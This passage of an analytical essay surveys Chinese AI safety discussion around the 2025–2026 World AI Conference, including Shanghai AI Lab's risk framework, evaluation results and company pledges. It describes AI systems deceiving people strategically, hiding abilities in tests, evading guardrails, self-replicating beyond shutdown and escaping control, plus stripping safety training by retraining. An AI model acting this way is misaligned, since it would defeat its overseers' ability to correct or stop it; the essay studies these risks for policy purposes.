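The science forum had the strongest official backing of the five. The corresponding plenary in 2025 dealt largely with frontier AI and its uses in research. *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (龙 and 王, 2026), a report for the state-run Science and Technology Daily, gave about half its space to who should decide the boundaries of safe AI. Even in the half about research, Sun Baode, a materials scientist, said that safety and controllability must always come first, a stronger position than the official line, which gives development and *anquan* equal weight.

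Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) proposed a three-level scheme to the forum. At the lowest level, fear of law and punishment deters wrongdoing. At the next, mathematics and algorithms make it impossible for the system to do harm. At the highest, the system shares human values and does not want to do harm. The wording echoes the Communist Party's anti-corruption slogan, under which officials should not dare, not be able and not wish to be corrupt. Xiong thought that most current work was stuck at the lowest level, very far from the other two. Deterrence does restrain people who might misuse AI, but it is much less clear how punishment would deter a model.

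Developers have usually added safety from outside, by patching holes and fitting guardrails. Gao Xinbo, the president of Xidian University, said this had stopped working because an AI that can reason, plan and use tools can also find the blind spots in its protection and deceive people strategically. The chair's statement of the same conference asked leading companies for guardrails, which a capable model could get around if Gao is right.

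Speakers at the science forum also discussed open-weight models, the kind that Chinese companies mostly publish. Jeff Wu, an independent researcher, favoured openness in principle and found it hard to imagine a future in which powerful AI was sealed off and outsiders didn't know how it worked, but he admitted that some knowledge could be too dangerous to spread. Sören Mindermann of Cambridge University thought the question was how to open a model. He suggested that developers remove the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from the training data, since it is hard to remove once a model has learned it, and that cloud providers check who their users are and reserve risky capabilities for people they trust.

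Only the filtering would do much to reduce the risk from a model whose weights are already public. Someone who has downloaded the model and owns enough computers doesn't need a cloud provider, so they avoid the identity check. Filtering also has a drawback, because vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge.

CnAISDA's event, a closed-door evening dialogue on 18 July, was smaller than its plenary the year before. More than 70 people attended, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). They included members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and other countries, and science officials from foreign embassies. Neither the institute's account nor the headlines of Concordia AI's newsletters on the conference mention a second safety plenary, which is weak evidence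 that there was none.

Andrew Yao opened the dialogue by listing three risks of frontier AI: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". The second presumably refers to agents that work for long periods and drift from what people wanted. The third is that people's ability to think may decline as they hand their thinking over to AI. Yao also described his Tsinghua team's work on automating the evaluation of frontier models, and argued that countries should build trust through open methods, shared standards and tests that others can repeat.

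The institute reports talks on safety benchmarks, assessing national AI capability, and a "maturity model" for grading how well organisations handle safety, followed by a discussion of how countries might recognise one another's standards. So CnAISDA's guests were still working on evaluation in the same week that the chair's statement left out the previous year's request for safety testing. Despite the dialogue's title, the institute's account contains almost nothing about power grids or banks. The institute also describes CnAISDA as "representing China" in its dealings with foreign safety institutes. This is a bolder description than Huo's, but it comes from one of the dialogue's co-hosts, not a ministry.

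Tsinghua helped to run another event at the conference that day, which drew a much larger audience. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) reports that more than 300 representatives of governments, UN agencies, companies and universities attended its forum on global governance.

Concordia AI's own forum met on the morning of 19 July. Concordia's newsletter lists Bengio, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson, Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, among the speakers, and open weights and recursive self-improvement among the subjects. The forum had added "agentic" to its name since 2024 and dropped "governance". A report by the state broadcaster CCTV, as carried in 第一财经's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026), mentioned more than 20 experts and five releases but did not name the speakers or the host. One theme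 it listed was the risk of agents escaping control (*shikong*) and how to manage such an emergency.

Xi had used that word two days earlier. Organisers usually fix the themes of a forum with 20 speakers well before it opens, so Concordia AI probably did not take the theme from him. The theme also filled a gap in the chair's statement, whose emergency mechanism was aimed at terrorists and criminals.

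Sixth Tone reported a wider shift in concern that year, from harmful content generated by language models to agents that plan, decide and use other tools. Its main source was Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, who said that experts at the forums feared threats were developing faster than society's defences. Tse also saw more discussion of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The closed dialogue's title and the chair's statement support his point about infrastructure, and the rules that Chinese regulators issued in May support the one about agents. This support matters because the event, the account of it and the expert comment often come from one organisation.

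### Fudan's report on superintelligence

The most unusual treatment of catastrophe in 2026 came from philosophers. A report on artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that surpasses human abilities, was released at Fudan University's forum on 17 July, which Alibaba's cloud business co-organised. Most of the forum was about other subjects. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026) also describes talks by officials from Cameroon and Cambodia, an index of AI governance in 40 economies and a program that assists with ethics reviews.

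In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the risk "existential", by which they mainly mean that superintelligence would change what human existence is like, rather than end it. They argue that the usual way of managing AI risk, identifying a danger, measuring it and then controlling it, "ceases to function" for AGI and superintelligence. One of their examples of this approach is the risk framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab.

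Yang and colleagues think the dangers of advanced AI grow out of long interaction between people and machines, whereas ordinary risk management treats a danger as an outside event with clear edges, like a flood. In their view, nobody can estimate the probability of these dangers, because both the machine's behaviour and people's dependence on it are unpredictable. The interaction also changes the people, so there is no fixed starting point from which to measure the harm. Borrowing from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, they call these risks "spherical", since people and AI form a shared sphere and the instability is inside it.

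Their main case is an American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini and later took his own life, after which his father sued the company. The case fits their claim that harm can build up over many conversations, and a test for weapons knowledge would not have caught it. But Gemini is not a superintelligence, and the case does not show that thresholds are useless against stronger systems. A laboratory can test whether a model is able to copy itself to another computer even if the laboratory doesn't know how likely the model is to do so.

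Elsewhere the report seems less alarming than its title suggests. One of its tables groups value alignment with privacy as an engineering issue unlikely to cause a social crisis, whereas many AI safety researchers would rank a failure of alignment as their top concern. Yang and colleagues also write that the ultimate purpose of setting an ethical agenda for AI is "to build a country strong in science and technology".

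One proposal is for ethical contracts between people and intelligent machines. Software would watch for conflicts of values and suspend any disputed action until people had decided. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *“Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI” Officially Released* (2026) adds that a committee representing various interests would ensure that humans had the final say.

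This works only if the machine stays suspended while the committee meets, and a system that people had lost control of would not. Yang and colleagues note a similar problem in alliances between nations, where a state that joined out of necessity may leave once it is strong enough. They call their own contract "positive" because it is meant to rest on something better than necessity, but it would have to bind a party stronger than any before it.

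## Safety frameworks and company pledges released at the conference

Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework, one of those criticized in the Fudan report, covers existing models. Evaluators can use it to test for some of the dangers that speakers in Shanghai had only described.

### A line at 45 degrees

Zhou Bowen, the lab's director, presented his "45-degree law" in the closing speech at Concordia AI's forum in July 2024. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, a 45-degree line marks equal progress in both. A developer that makes its models more capable without making them safer falls below the line. Concordia AI reports that Zhou's colleague Wang Yingchun put the ratio at about 1:1. Zhou also suggested red lines, with yellow lines before them as warnings.

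The idea fits Chinese official language, whose standard formula gives development and *anquan* (safety or security) equal weight. Zhou's graph shows roughly the same balance, which may be why an official from the economic planning agency praised the law a year later.

But a 1:1 ratio needs a unit on each axis, and researchers have no agreed unit of safety. Suppose a new model solves 80 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems, up from 40 per cent for its predecessor, and refuses 95 per cent of requests for dangerous recipes, up from 90 per cent. Capability has doubled while the refusal rate has barely moved, so the model seems to have dropped well below the line. But the share of dangerous requests it answers has halved, from 10 per cent to 5, which looks like as much progress as the doubling in capability. Both descriptions are correct, and the company would presumably publish the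 more favourable one.

The law also doesn't specify a starting point. A laboratory that begins far below the line and then improves capability and safety at the same rate will stay as far below it. It is also unclear whether a laboratory that has fallen behind must slow its work on capability or could spend more on safety and carry on as before. Zhou spoke of balancing investment in the two, but spending is a poor measure of safety, because a company can spend a great deal on a method that doesn't work.

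In 2025 Zhou proposed a scale of AGI from L1 to L5, with safety standards for each level. A system at L4, the "Architect", would exceed 99 per cent of human experts in many fields and should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities". Standards tied to levels are easier to apply than a ratio, since a developer can at least ask whether its model has reached L4, but testers would still need a way to tell whether a system is reflecting or only imitating reflection fluently.

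### From a slogan to a procedure

The lab and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at the 2025 conference, turning the coloured lines into a procedure. Concordia AI calls it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It resembles the safety frameworks of Western AI companies, but those are promises companies make about their own models, while this is a voluntary guideline for any developer.

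The framework has six stages. In the first, risk identification, the developer lists the ways its model could do severe harm. These fall into four groups: misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks such as collusion between AI agents.

The framework then defines two thresholds. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is a threat scenario that could lead to it. To draw these lines, the developer uses "E-T-C analysis" to work out how the harm could come about from the deployment environment (where the model runs and under whose supervision), the threat source (such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model's own misaligned goals) and the enabling capability (the skill without which the harm could not happen).

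In the analysis stage, the developer tests the model against these lines, and in the evaluation stage, it places the model in one of three zones. Green models can go into routine use with continuous monitoring. Yellow models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red model, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

The zone then determines the mitigation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) summarises version 2.0 of the framework, from July 2026, as having three main tools for yellow models: identity checks on users, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how customers use it. Governance, the last stage, consists of risk committees, review boards and clear lines of responsibility inside the company.

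For example, the red-line outcome for self-replication, which worried the Shanghai experts in 2018, might be a model that has copied itself so widely that nobody can switch it off. This could happen if a company lets a model rent cloud servers without approval (E), training has left the model with a tendency to keep itself running (T), and the model can move its weights, its code and the software they need to a new machine and start them there (C).

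In a self-replication test, a model that gets stuck while installing the software would be in the green zone because it lacks the capability. A model that produces a working copy of itself inside a sealed network would trigger the kind of early warning a yellow line is meant to give, since only its environment prevents it from spreading. The developer could still sell that model if it blocked the model's access to its own weights and to accounts that can rent servers. A model that copies itself to outside machines without supervision, and starts new copies faster than engineers can delete them, would be in the red zone. A developer would hope to stop well before that point.

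### Eighteen models

Shanghai AI Lab published its first results alongside the framework. Its technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers 18 language models: eight from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, nine from American companies and one from the French company Mistral. The lab also builds models, but the report covers none of them. An update with the same title, published in February 2026, covers a shorter list of risks.

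| Risk area | The danger | Result in July 2025 | In the February 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | A model finds weaknesses in computer systems and attacks them | No model crossed the yellow line | Kept, with more complex scenarios |
| Biological and chemical risks | A model gives people hazardous knowledge or laboratory help | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models | Left out |
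| Persuasion and manipulation | A model shifts opinions, often by unfair means | Most models yellow | Kept; covers models persuading other models |
| Strategic deception and scheming | A model lies under pressure or hides its abilities in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Kept, as "strategic deception" |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | A model seems to share its developers' goal but secretly pursues another | No model crossed the yellow line | Kept; now about agents that go wrong as they add memories and tools |
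| Self-replication | A model sets up a working copy of itself without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Kept |
| Collusion | Several agents commit fraud together | No zone assigned | Left out |

No model that the lab tested in 2025 crossed a red line. However, the lab tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, not o3 or Claude Opus 4, the larger models that the two companies had already released. A framework for frontier risk should start with the most capable systems, since they are the most likely to cross a red line.

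The biological and chemical result, "could not rule out", is the hardest to classify because the framework has three zones and none for uncertain results. The lab said it would need detailed threat modelling to go further. A cautious developer would treat such a model as yellow until someone showed otherwise, while a hurried one would say that nobody had shown it to be dangerous. The February update might have settled the question, but it left out biological and chemical risks.

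Only the reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were in the yellow zone for deception and for self-replication, the two areas closest to loss of control. This result is also a warning, because developers had made reasoning a standard feature of leading models by 2026.

The lab also measured general ability with 12 benchmarks, so it had figures for both of Zhou's axes. Ability rose steeply between generations. The 32-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen series, for example, went from 23.3 to 76.7 per cent on a mathematics competition. Over the same period, the safety scores of newly released models gradually declined in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. No choice of units could put the models on a 45-degree line when ability was rising and these safety scores were falling. The lab's report is therefore the best evidence that developers were not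 following its director's law.

The year-on-year comparison is weaker for uncontrolled research and development because the meaning of the phrase changed. Neither meaning quite matches the recursive self-improvement that Zheng Nanning had warned about.

The lab has also worked on remedies. Zhou announced three efforts under the name SafeWork: a reasoning model trained to consider safety as it thinks, a platform for training similar models, and a project on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check code written by AI agents. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the agent that wrote it has the aims its developers intended. The February update also tested ways of reducing the risks it measured, which the 2025 edition had largely left to the framework.

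### The yellow zone without a gate

Thirteen of the 18 models were open-weight and five were closed. Most of the 18 were yellow for persuasion, so anyone could already download at least five yellow models. The framework prescribed controlled deployment for yellow models, but developers no longer controlled how these open-weight ones were deployed.

Tse and colleagues tried to fix this in November 2026. They work at Concordia AI and at Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They drew partly on a workshop that Concordia AI and the research organisation FAR.AI held at that year's WAIC. They point out that version 2.0's tools for yellow models all depend on a developer who stands between the model and its users.

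Tse and colleagues' main change is to judge a model by the most dangerous version somebody could make of it. Safety training is easy to remove. Researchers have retrained a model on as few as ten unrelated examples and recovered knowledge it had supposedly unlearned. Most people lack the skill to do this to a large model, but a professional team can remove the safeguards once and post the result for everyone else. Tse and colleagues therefore want an open-weight model to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

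The framework also adds a fourth factor, R, for society's resilience. Good cybersecurity raises R, as does a rule that companies selling synthetic DNA must check what customers order. A release crosses the threshold when E, T and C together "outpace what R can absorb". None of these terms has a number, and the framework recommends a "holistic judgment" over a test for each one. Two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a company that had already set a launch date would have a reason to rate R highly.

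The zones therefore have different criteria for open-weight models. A model is green, and its developer may publish it in full, only if its uncensored and maliciously retrained variants would also be acceptable. The developer of a yellow model releases it in stages, only to vetted researchers, or through an online service while deciding whether to publish the weights. Z.AI uses its own August 2026 release of GLM-5.3 as an example. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

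A red model is not released. If the danger is discovered only after release, the developer cannot withdraw the model, and other people have to prepare for the consequences. Tse and colleagues therefore give priority to measures applied before release, above all filtering the training data, as Sören Mindermann had suggested at the science forum in July. Filtering fails, however, if a user gives the model the missing information, for instance by connecting it to a database.

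The new framework leaves out loss of control because of a lack of substantial evidence that publishing model weights makes it worse. The omission is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. If a model resisted its operators, a developer that had kept the weights private could take it offline everywhere, but one that had published them could only ask people to delete their copies. The evidence may be lacking only because no widely used model has yet behaved this way.

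### Concordia AI's risk indices

In 2025 Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to repeat such tests regularly, since a test of 18 models goes out of date within months. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, it tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, but not persuasion. The platform was the first in China to concentrate on catastrophic risks, and it monitored the biological and chemical risks that Shanghai AI Lab later dropped.

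Companies already published assessments of their own models, but without a common format, so readers could not compare them. An outside body that tests every model on the same questions each quarter makes comparison possible and has less to gain from flattering results, although Concordia AI still has an interest in safety looking important.

Its report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety with respect to loss of control stagnated. The headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described the trends as "splitting apart". The two kinds of safety can easily diverge, because a developer can teach a model to refuse requests for nerve agents without making it any more honest about its own actions. Zhou's graph has a single axis for safety, so the improvement on misuse would hide the stagnation on loss of control.

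Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its risk-monitoring platform at WAIC on 19 July 2026, two days after Xi's speech. In August it announced that the risk indices had risen "severalfold" as "multiple models" crossed a "key threshold". This is the most alarming result in any release connected with the conference, but a threshold on a monitoring index is not necessarily a red line in the lab's sense. An index built from test results can also triple without the chance of a disaster tripling. The rise came with a new version of the platform, so a change in method may account for part of it. Still, it is consistent with the lab's finding a year earlier that newer models scored worse on safety in several areas.

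### What the companies promised

CAICT asked companies for pledges, and in December 2024, 17 of them signed a set of six AI safety commitments. The framework and the platform, by contrast, do not commit companies to anything. The first five commitments were to set up safety teams, test models, protect data, secure their infrastructure and be transparent about their models. The sixth was to advance research on frontier safety, and it mentioned agents and embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines).

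CAICT released a revised version of the commitments at the WAIC 2025 safety plenary. The first five were unchanged. The sixth was expanded to include "preventing safety and security risks in frontier fields" and better assessment of how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. On paper, preventing risks is a stronger duty than researching them. But the revised commitment no longer mentions agents or embodied AI and does not define the frontier risks, so a signatory that had promised work on agents could now choose its own frontier field. A new seventh commitment covers international dialogue and the exchange of good practice in identifying, assessing and reducing risks.

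The number of signatories rose to 22 with the addition of phone makers Honor and Vivo, cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None is known mainly for building frontier models, so the increase shows that the pledge had become respectable across the industry but adds little control over the most capable systems. CAICT and an industry alliance, the AIIA, also published 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI found them fairly generic and not very informative about what any particular company does.

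None of the seven commitments requires a company to withhold a dangerous model. A company could sign them all, test its model thoroughly, find that it copies itself to other machines, and still release it without violating any of them. Under the lab's framework, the same result would at least trigger stronger controls.

In early February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed separate commitments on agent safety through the AIIA, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The topic had dropped out of the main pledge seven months earlier. The main list had no comparable development that spring.

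CAICT also added substance to the pledge to test models. On 10 February it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which adds deception, loss of control, models' self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. In 2025, by contrast, its published results had narrowed to covering only made-up answers and the security of coding models. Its testing plans for the first half of 2026, however, covered only part of the new range. The first results were for agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT has usually published such results without naming the models, so customers cannot use them to tell which signatories have kept their promises.

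## Who and what drove the change

Between 2019, when Jack Ma dismissed AI risk, and 2026, when Xi warned about it, leading Chinese scientists began to address catastrophic risk, Chinese models nearly caught up with American ones, and Beijing set out to shape global AI rules. Any of these developments could have changed what people said at WAIC. Because they overlapped, their dates are the best way to separate their effects.

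| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | A science-ministry committee asks that AI always stay under human control |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| July 2023 | China's ambassador to the United Nations warns of risks beyond human control |
| October 2023 | Xi launches the Global AI Governance Initiative; Chinese and Western scientists hold their first dialogue on AI safety |
| November 2023 | China signs the Bletchley Declaration in Britain |
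| July 2024 | The Party leadership calls for oversight of AI safety |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA makes its debut in Paris |
| April 2025 | The Politburo holds its second study session on AI |
| July 2025 | Scientists sign the Shanghai Consensus; WAIC holds its first safety plenary |
| May 2026 | Xi and Donald Trump meet in Beijing |
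| July 2026 | Xi gives the WAIC keynote |
| November 2026 | The Party's main theory journal warns of a threat to human survival |

### Scientists and their foreign contacts

Professors have more influence on AI policy in China than in the United States. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that they fill the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese company bosses are less eager and less able than American ones to shape the public debate. A few well-placed scientists could therefore have a lot of influence.

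*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names several of them. Andrew Yao trains many of the country's best computer scientists at Tsinghua University, and Xi has written him a public letter praising his research. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of human extinction. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, leads a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and security. Zhang Ya-Qin, who demanded red lines at the 2024 safety forum, belongs to the same circle.

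Sheehan dates the first signs of concern among such people to about 2020, when Yao began to mention safety in his talks. In a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence, Gao Wen and his co-authors argued that a system able to improve itself could far surpass human abilities. They warned that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Western researchers had made the argument before, but Gao sat on several government advisory bodies.

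The best evidence that scientists influenced policy is the phrase "always under human control". As Sheehan notes, Xue chaired the ministry committee that seems to have used it first, two years before it appeared in Xi's initiative. The phrase is specific enough that the initiative's drafters probably took it from the committee, directly or through another document, though they may not have adopted the scientists' reasons for it. It took nearly three more years to reach the WAIC stage, so something besides the scientists' efforts must explain the timing.

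Foreign contacts gave the Chinese scientists allies and a regular occasion to speak about AI risk. Yao, Zhang, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London since October 2023. The participants spend a few days agreeing on a statement and then sign it. In Beijing, in March 2024, they recommended red lines for frontier AI. The signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu (now also known as Z.AI). Two months later, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the international safety commitments that other AI companies made in Seoul. The dialogue may have led Zhipu to sign, or Zhang Peng may have signed both because he already agreed with them.

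The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 and ended the day before WAIC opened. It produced the Shanghai Consensus, which warns that future systems may deceive people and escape their control. According to Concordia AI, it made three demands:

- Developers of frontier AI should give assurance that their systems are safe.
- Countries should commit to global red lines on how AI systems behave, in a form that others can verify.
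- Governments and others should invest in research on AI that is safe by design.

Yao, Xue and Fu Ying signed the IDAIS statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, researchers from Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun, was one of the few signatories from industry. Earlier IDAIS statements had treated the danger as mostly in the future, but this one said that some existing systems already undermined their makers' control. A former vice-minister and employees of a state-backed laboratory could endorse such a claim in China without apparent political risk.

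The Consensus came too late to have started the change. Xi's initiative was already 21 months old, and the Politburo had discussed AI risk in April. The first IDAIS meeting is also an unlikely cause of the initiative, because both date from the same month and officials must have started drafting the initiative earlier. Premier Li Qiang, who spoke the day after the Shanghai meeting ended, named no specific risks.

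Hinton also met officials during what appears to have been his first visit to China. Before the conference, he, Yao, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member. Chen told them that Shanghai was coordinating development with safety. During the conference, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology, and told him that AI "poses multiple safety risks and must remain under human control". Long replied that China attached great importance to both development and safety.

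Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control in these meetings, but the official accounts do not list the risks they discussed. Chen and Long replied with stock phrases. Officials also had other reasons to receive a Nobel laureate, such as good publicity for Shanghai. A year later, Chen gave the welcoming speech before Xi's keynote, which shows he had access to the president but not that he passed on Hinton's argument.

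Lectures to the Politburo are a more direct route to the leadership. Three scientists or officials known to have lectured there on AI or related technology have also warned in public about catastrophic risks: Gao, who lectured in 2018, Zheng Nanning (April 2025) and Yu Xiaohui (January 2026). Only Yu is known to have warned publicly before lecturing. Gao's paper came three years after his lecture, and Zheng's slide about AI escaping control came three months after his. Gao also described AGI as a distant possibility at WAIC in 2024. Yao, who is not known to have lectured to the Politburo, was more alarmed, telling the same conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

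### The people who built the venues

CnAISDA exists because of what Singer and colleagues call "policy entrepreneurs", experts who push an idea through a political system. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and some of the Chinese experts wanted one for China. In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea on a panel in Beijing, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. A month later, a plenum of the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety.

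Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the Chinese institute. Some set up their own organisations, and websites appeared with claims to represent the country. In September, Zeng mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" on a slide at the United Nations. The version Fu Ying presented in Paris in February 2025 combined existing bodies, including Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, so the government did not have to choose a winner.

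The founders wrote their concerns into CnAISDA's first document, which proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The government's motives were probably different. Singer and colleagues think it backed the network mainly to take part in international discussions. Their evidence includes the network's English-only website and its lack of a visible budget or staff. The network's Chinese name puts development before safety, reversing the order in its English name.

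In June 2025, Singer and colleagues also wrote that WAIC the following month would test the network's influence at home, by whether top leaders engaged seriously with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. That summer, the founders had more influence on the programme than on the leadership. CnAISDA got its plenary, but the premier's speech was vaguer about risk than the year before, and the companies' revised pledge left frontier risks undefined.

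Concordia AI's influence had similar limits. Besides its work at WAIC, it had a staff member on the writing team of the Bengio-led International AI Safety Report. Without Concordia, WAIC would probably have had far less detailed talk about catastrophe from 2024 onwards, but running a forum on the conference's third morning did not give it influence over a president's speech on the first.

AI risk was an opportunity for Shanghai. Sheehan thinks Chen Jining is personally interested in AI and may one day have a national role in the field. By 2026 the city had become the headquarters of WAICO, an intergovernmental organisation that 29 countries founded there the day before Xi spoke.

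Shanghai's ambition to become a centre of AI governance explains why the leadership made its statements at WAIC instead of at the rival internet conference in Wuzhen, but not why those statements mentioned loss of control. The city could have achieved that ambition by hosting talks on standards, training and cheap computing power, which is what most of WAICO's members want from the organisation.

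### Chinese models near the frontier

In DigiChina's collection, Xiaomeng Lu attributes the timing to the progress of Chinese models. When those models lagged, decision-makers saw the safety of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build their products, as a distant concern and thought it enough to regulate applications. Beijing began to talk more about safety once Chinese models approached the frontier.

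Greater capability could lead to greater concern for two reasons. A country that builds powerful models may suffer an accident with one of them. Singer and colleagues expect this to weigh on Chinese leaders in particular, because China's internet controls keep most foreign chatbots away from ordinary users, so problems at home are more likely to come from a Chinese system. Lu puts more weight on reputation, arguing that a country that wants to lead and to sell its models abroad has to show that it understands foreigners' worries. As an example of those worries, Lu cites the 2025 Call for AI Red Lines, whose more than 200 signatories included former heads of state.

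The timing of several events supports Lu. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which put Chinese models at the global frontier. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, soon met Li Qiang and Xi, and in April the Politburo spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" at a study session. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in the week of Xi's keynote. Zhou Li reports, in a September 2026 essay for a Chinese reading society, that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 fourth among 189 models, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

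The years before 2025 fit less well. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which the Party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. The Party felt strong from 2020 to late 2022, when Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and wrote rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Those rules protected the Party's control of information. Apart from the 2021 committee's phrase, catastrophic risk hardly featured in official texts.

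ChatGPT then showed that China was behind, and the cycle reversed. Regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI after experts and companies objected. Within a ten-month period, however, Xi endorsed human control of AI, China signed a declaration about "catastrophic harm" from frontier models, and the Party plenum asked for safety oversight. This conflicts with Lu's account, which implies that official interest in catastrophic risk should have stayed low until early 2025. Lu could answer, correctly, that the earlier confidence concerned facial recognition and not general-purpose models, but that does not explain why concern grew while China's general-purpose models were behind.

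The plenum's request is important evidence of the leadership's own concerns, because the Party addressed it to its officials rather than to foreigners. Sheehan notes that it appeared in a section on public safety, after food, drugs and biosecurity. He concludes that the request referred to large-scale threats to the public, although an official explainer mentioned only milder dangers, such as those to jobs and privacy. An official in Jiangsu province then wrote in the *People's Daily* about research on "frontier safety technology". So the leadership was already interested in serious risks from AI six months before R1, even if it had not decided which ones.

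Being close to the frontier has not necessarily made Chinese developers more worried, either. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. He says they think American companies are dealing with the hard problems of alignment and security, and expect to build on that work. If Chorzempa is right, a Chinese laboratory could catch up with its rivals and still regard safety as other companies' responsibility.

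### A seat at the table, then the chair

Chinese diplomats were talking about loss of control before Xi's initiative. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, the ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries must stop AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse" and make sure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". The speech appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns on extinction risk. Zhang's speech was more concrete than Xi's keynote three years later, which did not mention shutting anything down. The Chinese scientist Zeng Yi gave the Council a similar warning, also in July 2023, when he briefed it on extinction.

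China's wish for influence would explain much of this. Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit despite objections at home. Sheehan points out that Chinese officials had long feared exclusion from international rule-making, and that signing the declaration let them keep taking part without obliging them to do anything. If influence was the motive, China would have signed a declaration about almost any danger that the US and Britain had chosen to discuss.

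Even so, the summit strengthened the people who did care about the danger. A government that wants to attend meetings on catastrophic risk needs experts who can discuss it, and those experts can then ask for an institute like the ones other countries have. Singer and colleagues explain the creation of CnAISDA in roughly this way, with officials acting for diplomatic reasons and scientists out of genuine concern.

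The US retreat from AI safety in 2025 gave China an opening to lead on the issue. Trump cancelled the previous administration's main order on AI within hours of taking office. At the Paris summit where CnAISDA made its debut, his vice-president, JD Vance, said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Li's WAIC speech that July was the obvious occasion for Beijing to claim the international lead on catastrophic risk, but he used it to propose a new organisation and to offer AI as a public good.

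Those offers suited the audience China was courting. DW reports that WAICO's founders include Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 12 Asian and 10 African countries. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's collection, describes the organisation as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. Sheehan found Xi's phrase about AI escaping control striking because the speech was aimed largely at developing countries and foreign business, and a warning that AI may escape control is an odd message for prospective customers.

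Relations with Washington may have been another diplomatic motive. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up a governmental dialogue on AI after Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May 2026. A keynote two months later that took loss of control seriously would have shown the Americans that there was something to discuss. The dates fit, but no available account of the drafting says that this was the purpose.

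### Events, from ChatGPT to the attacks of 2026

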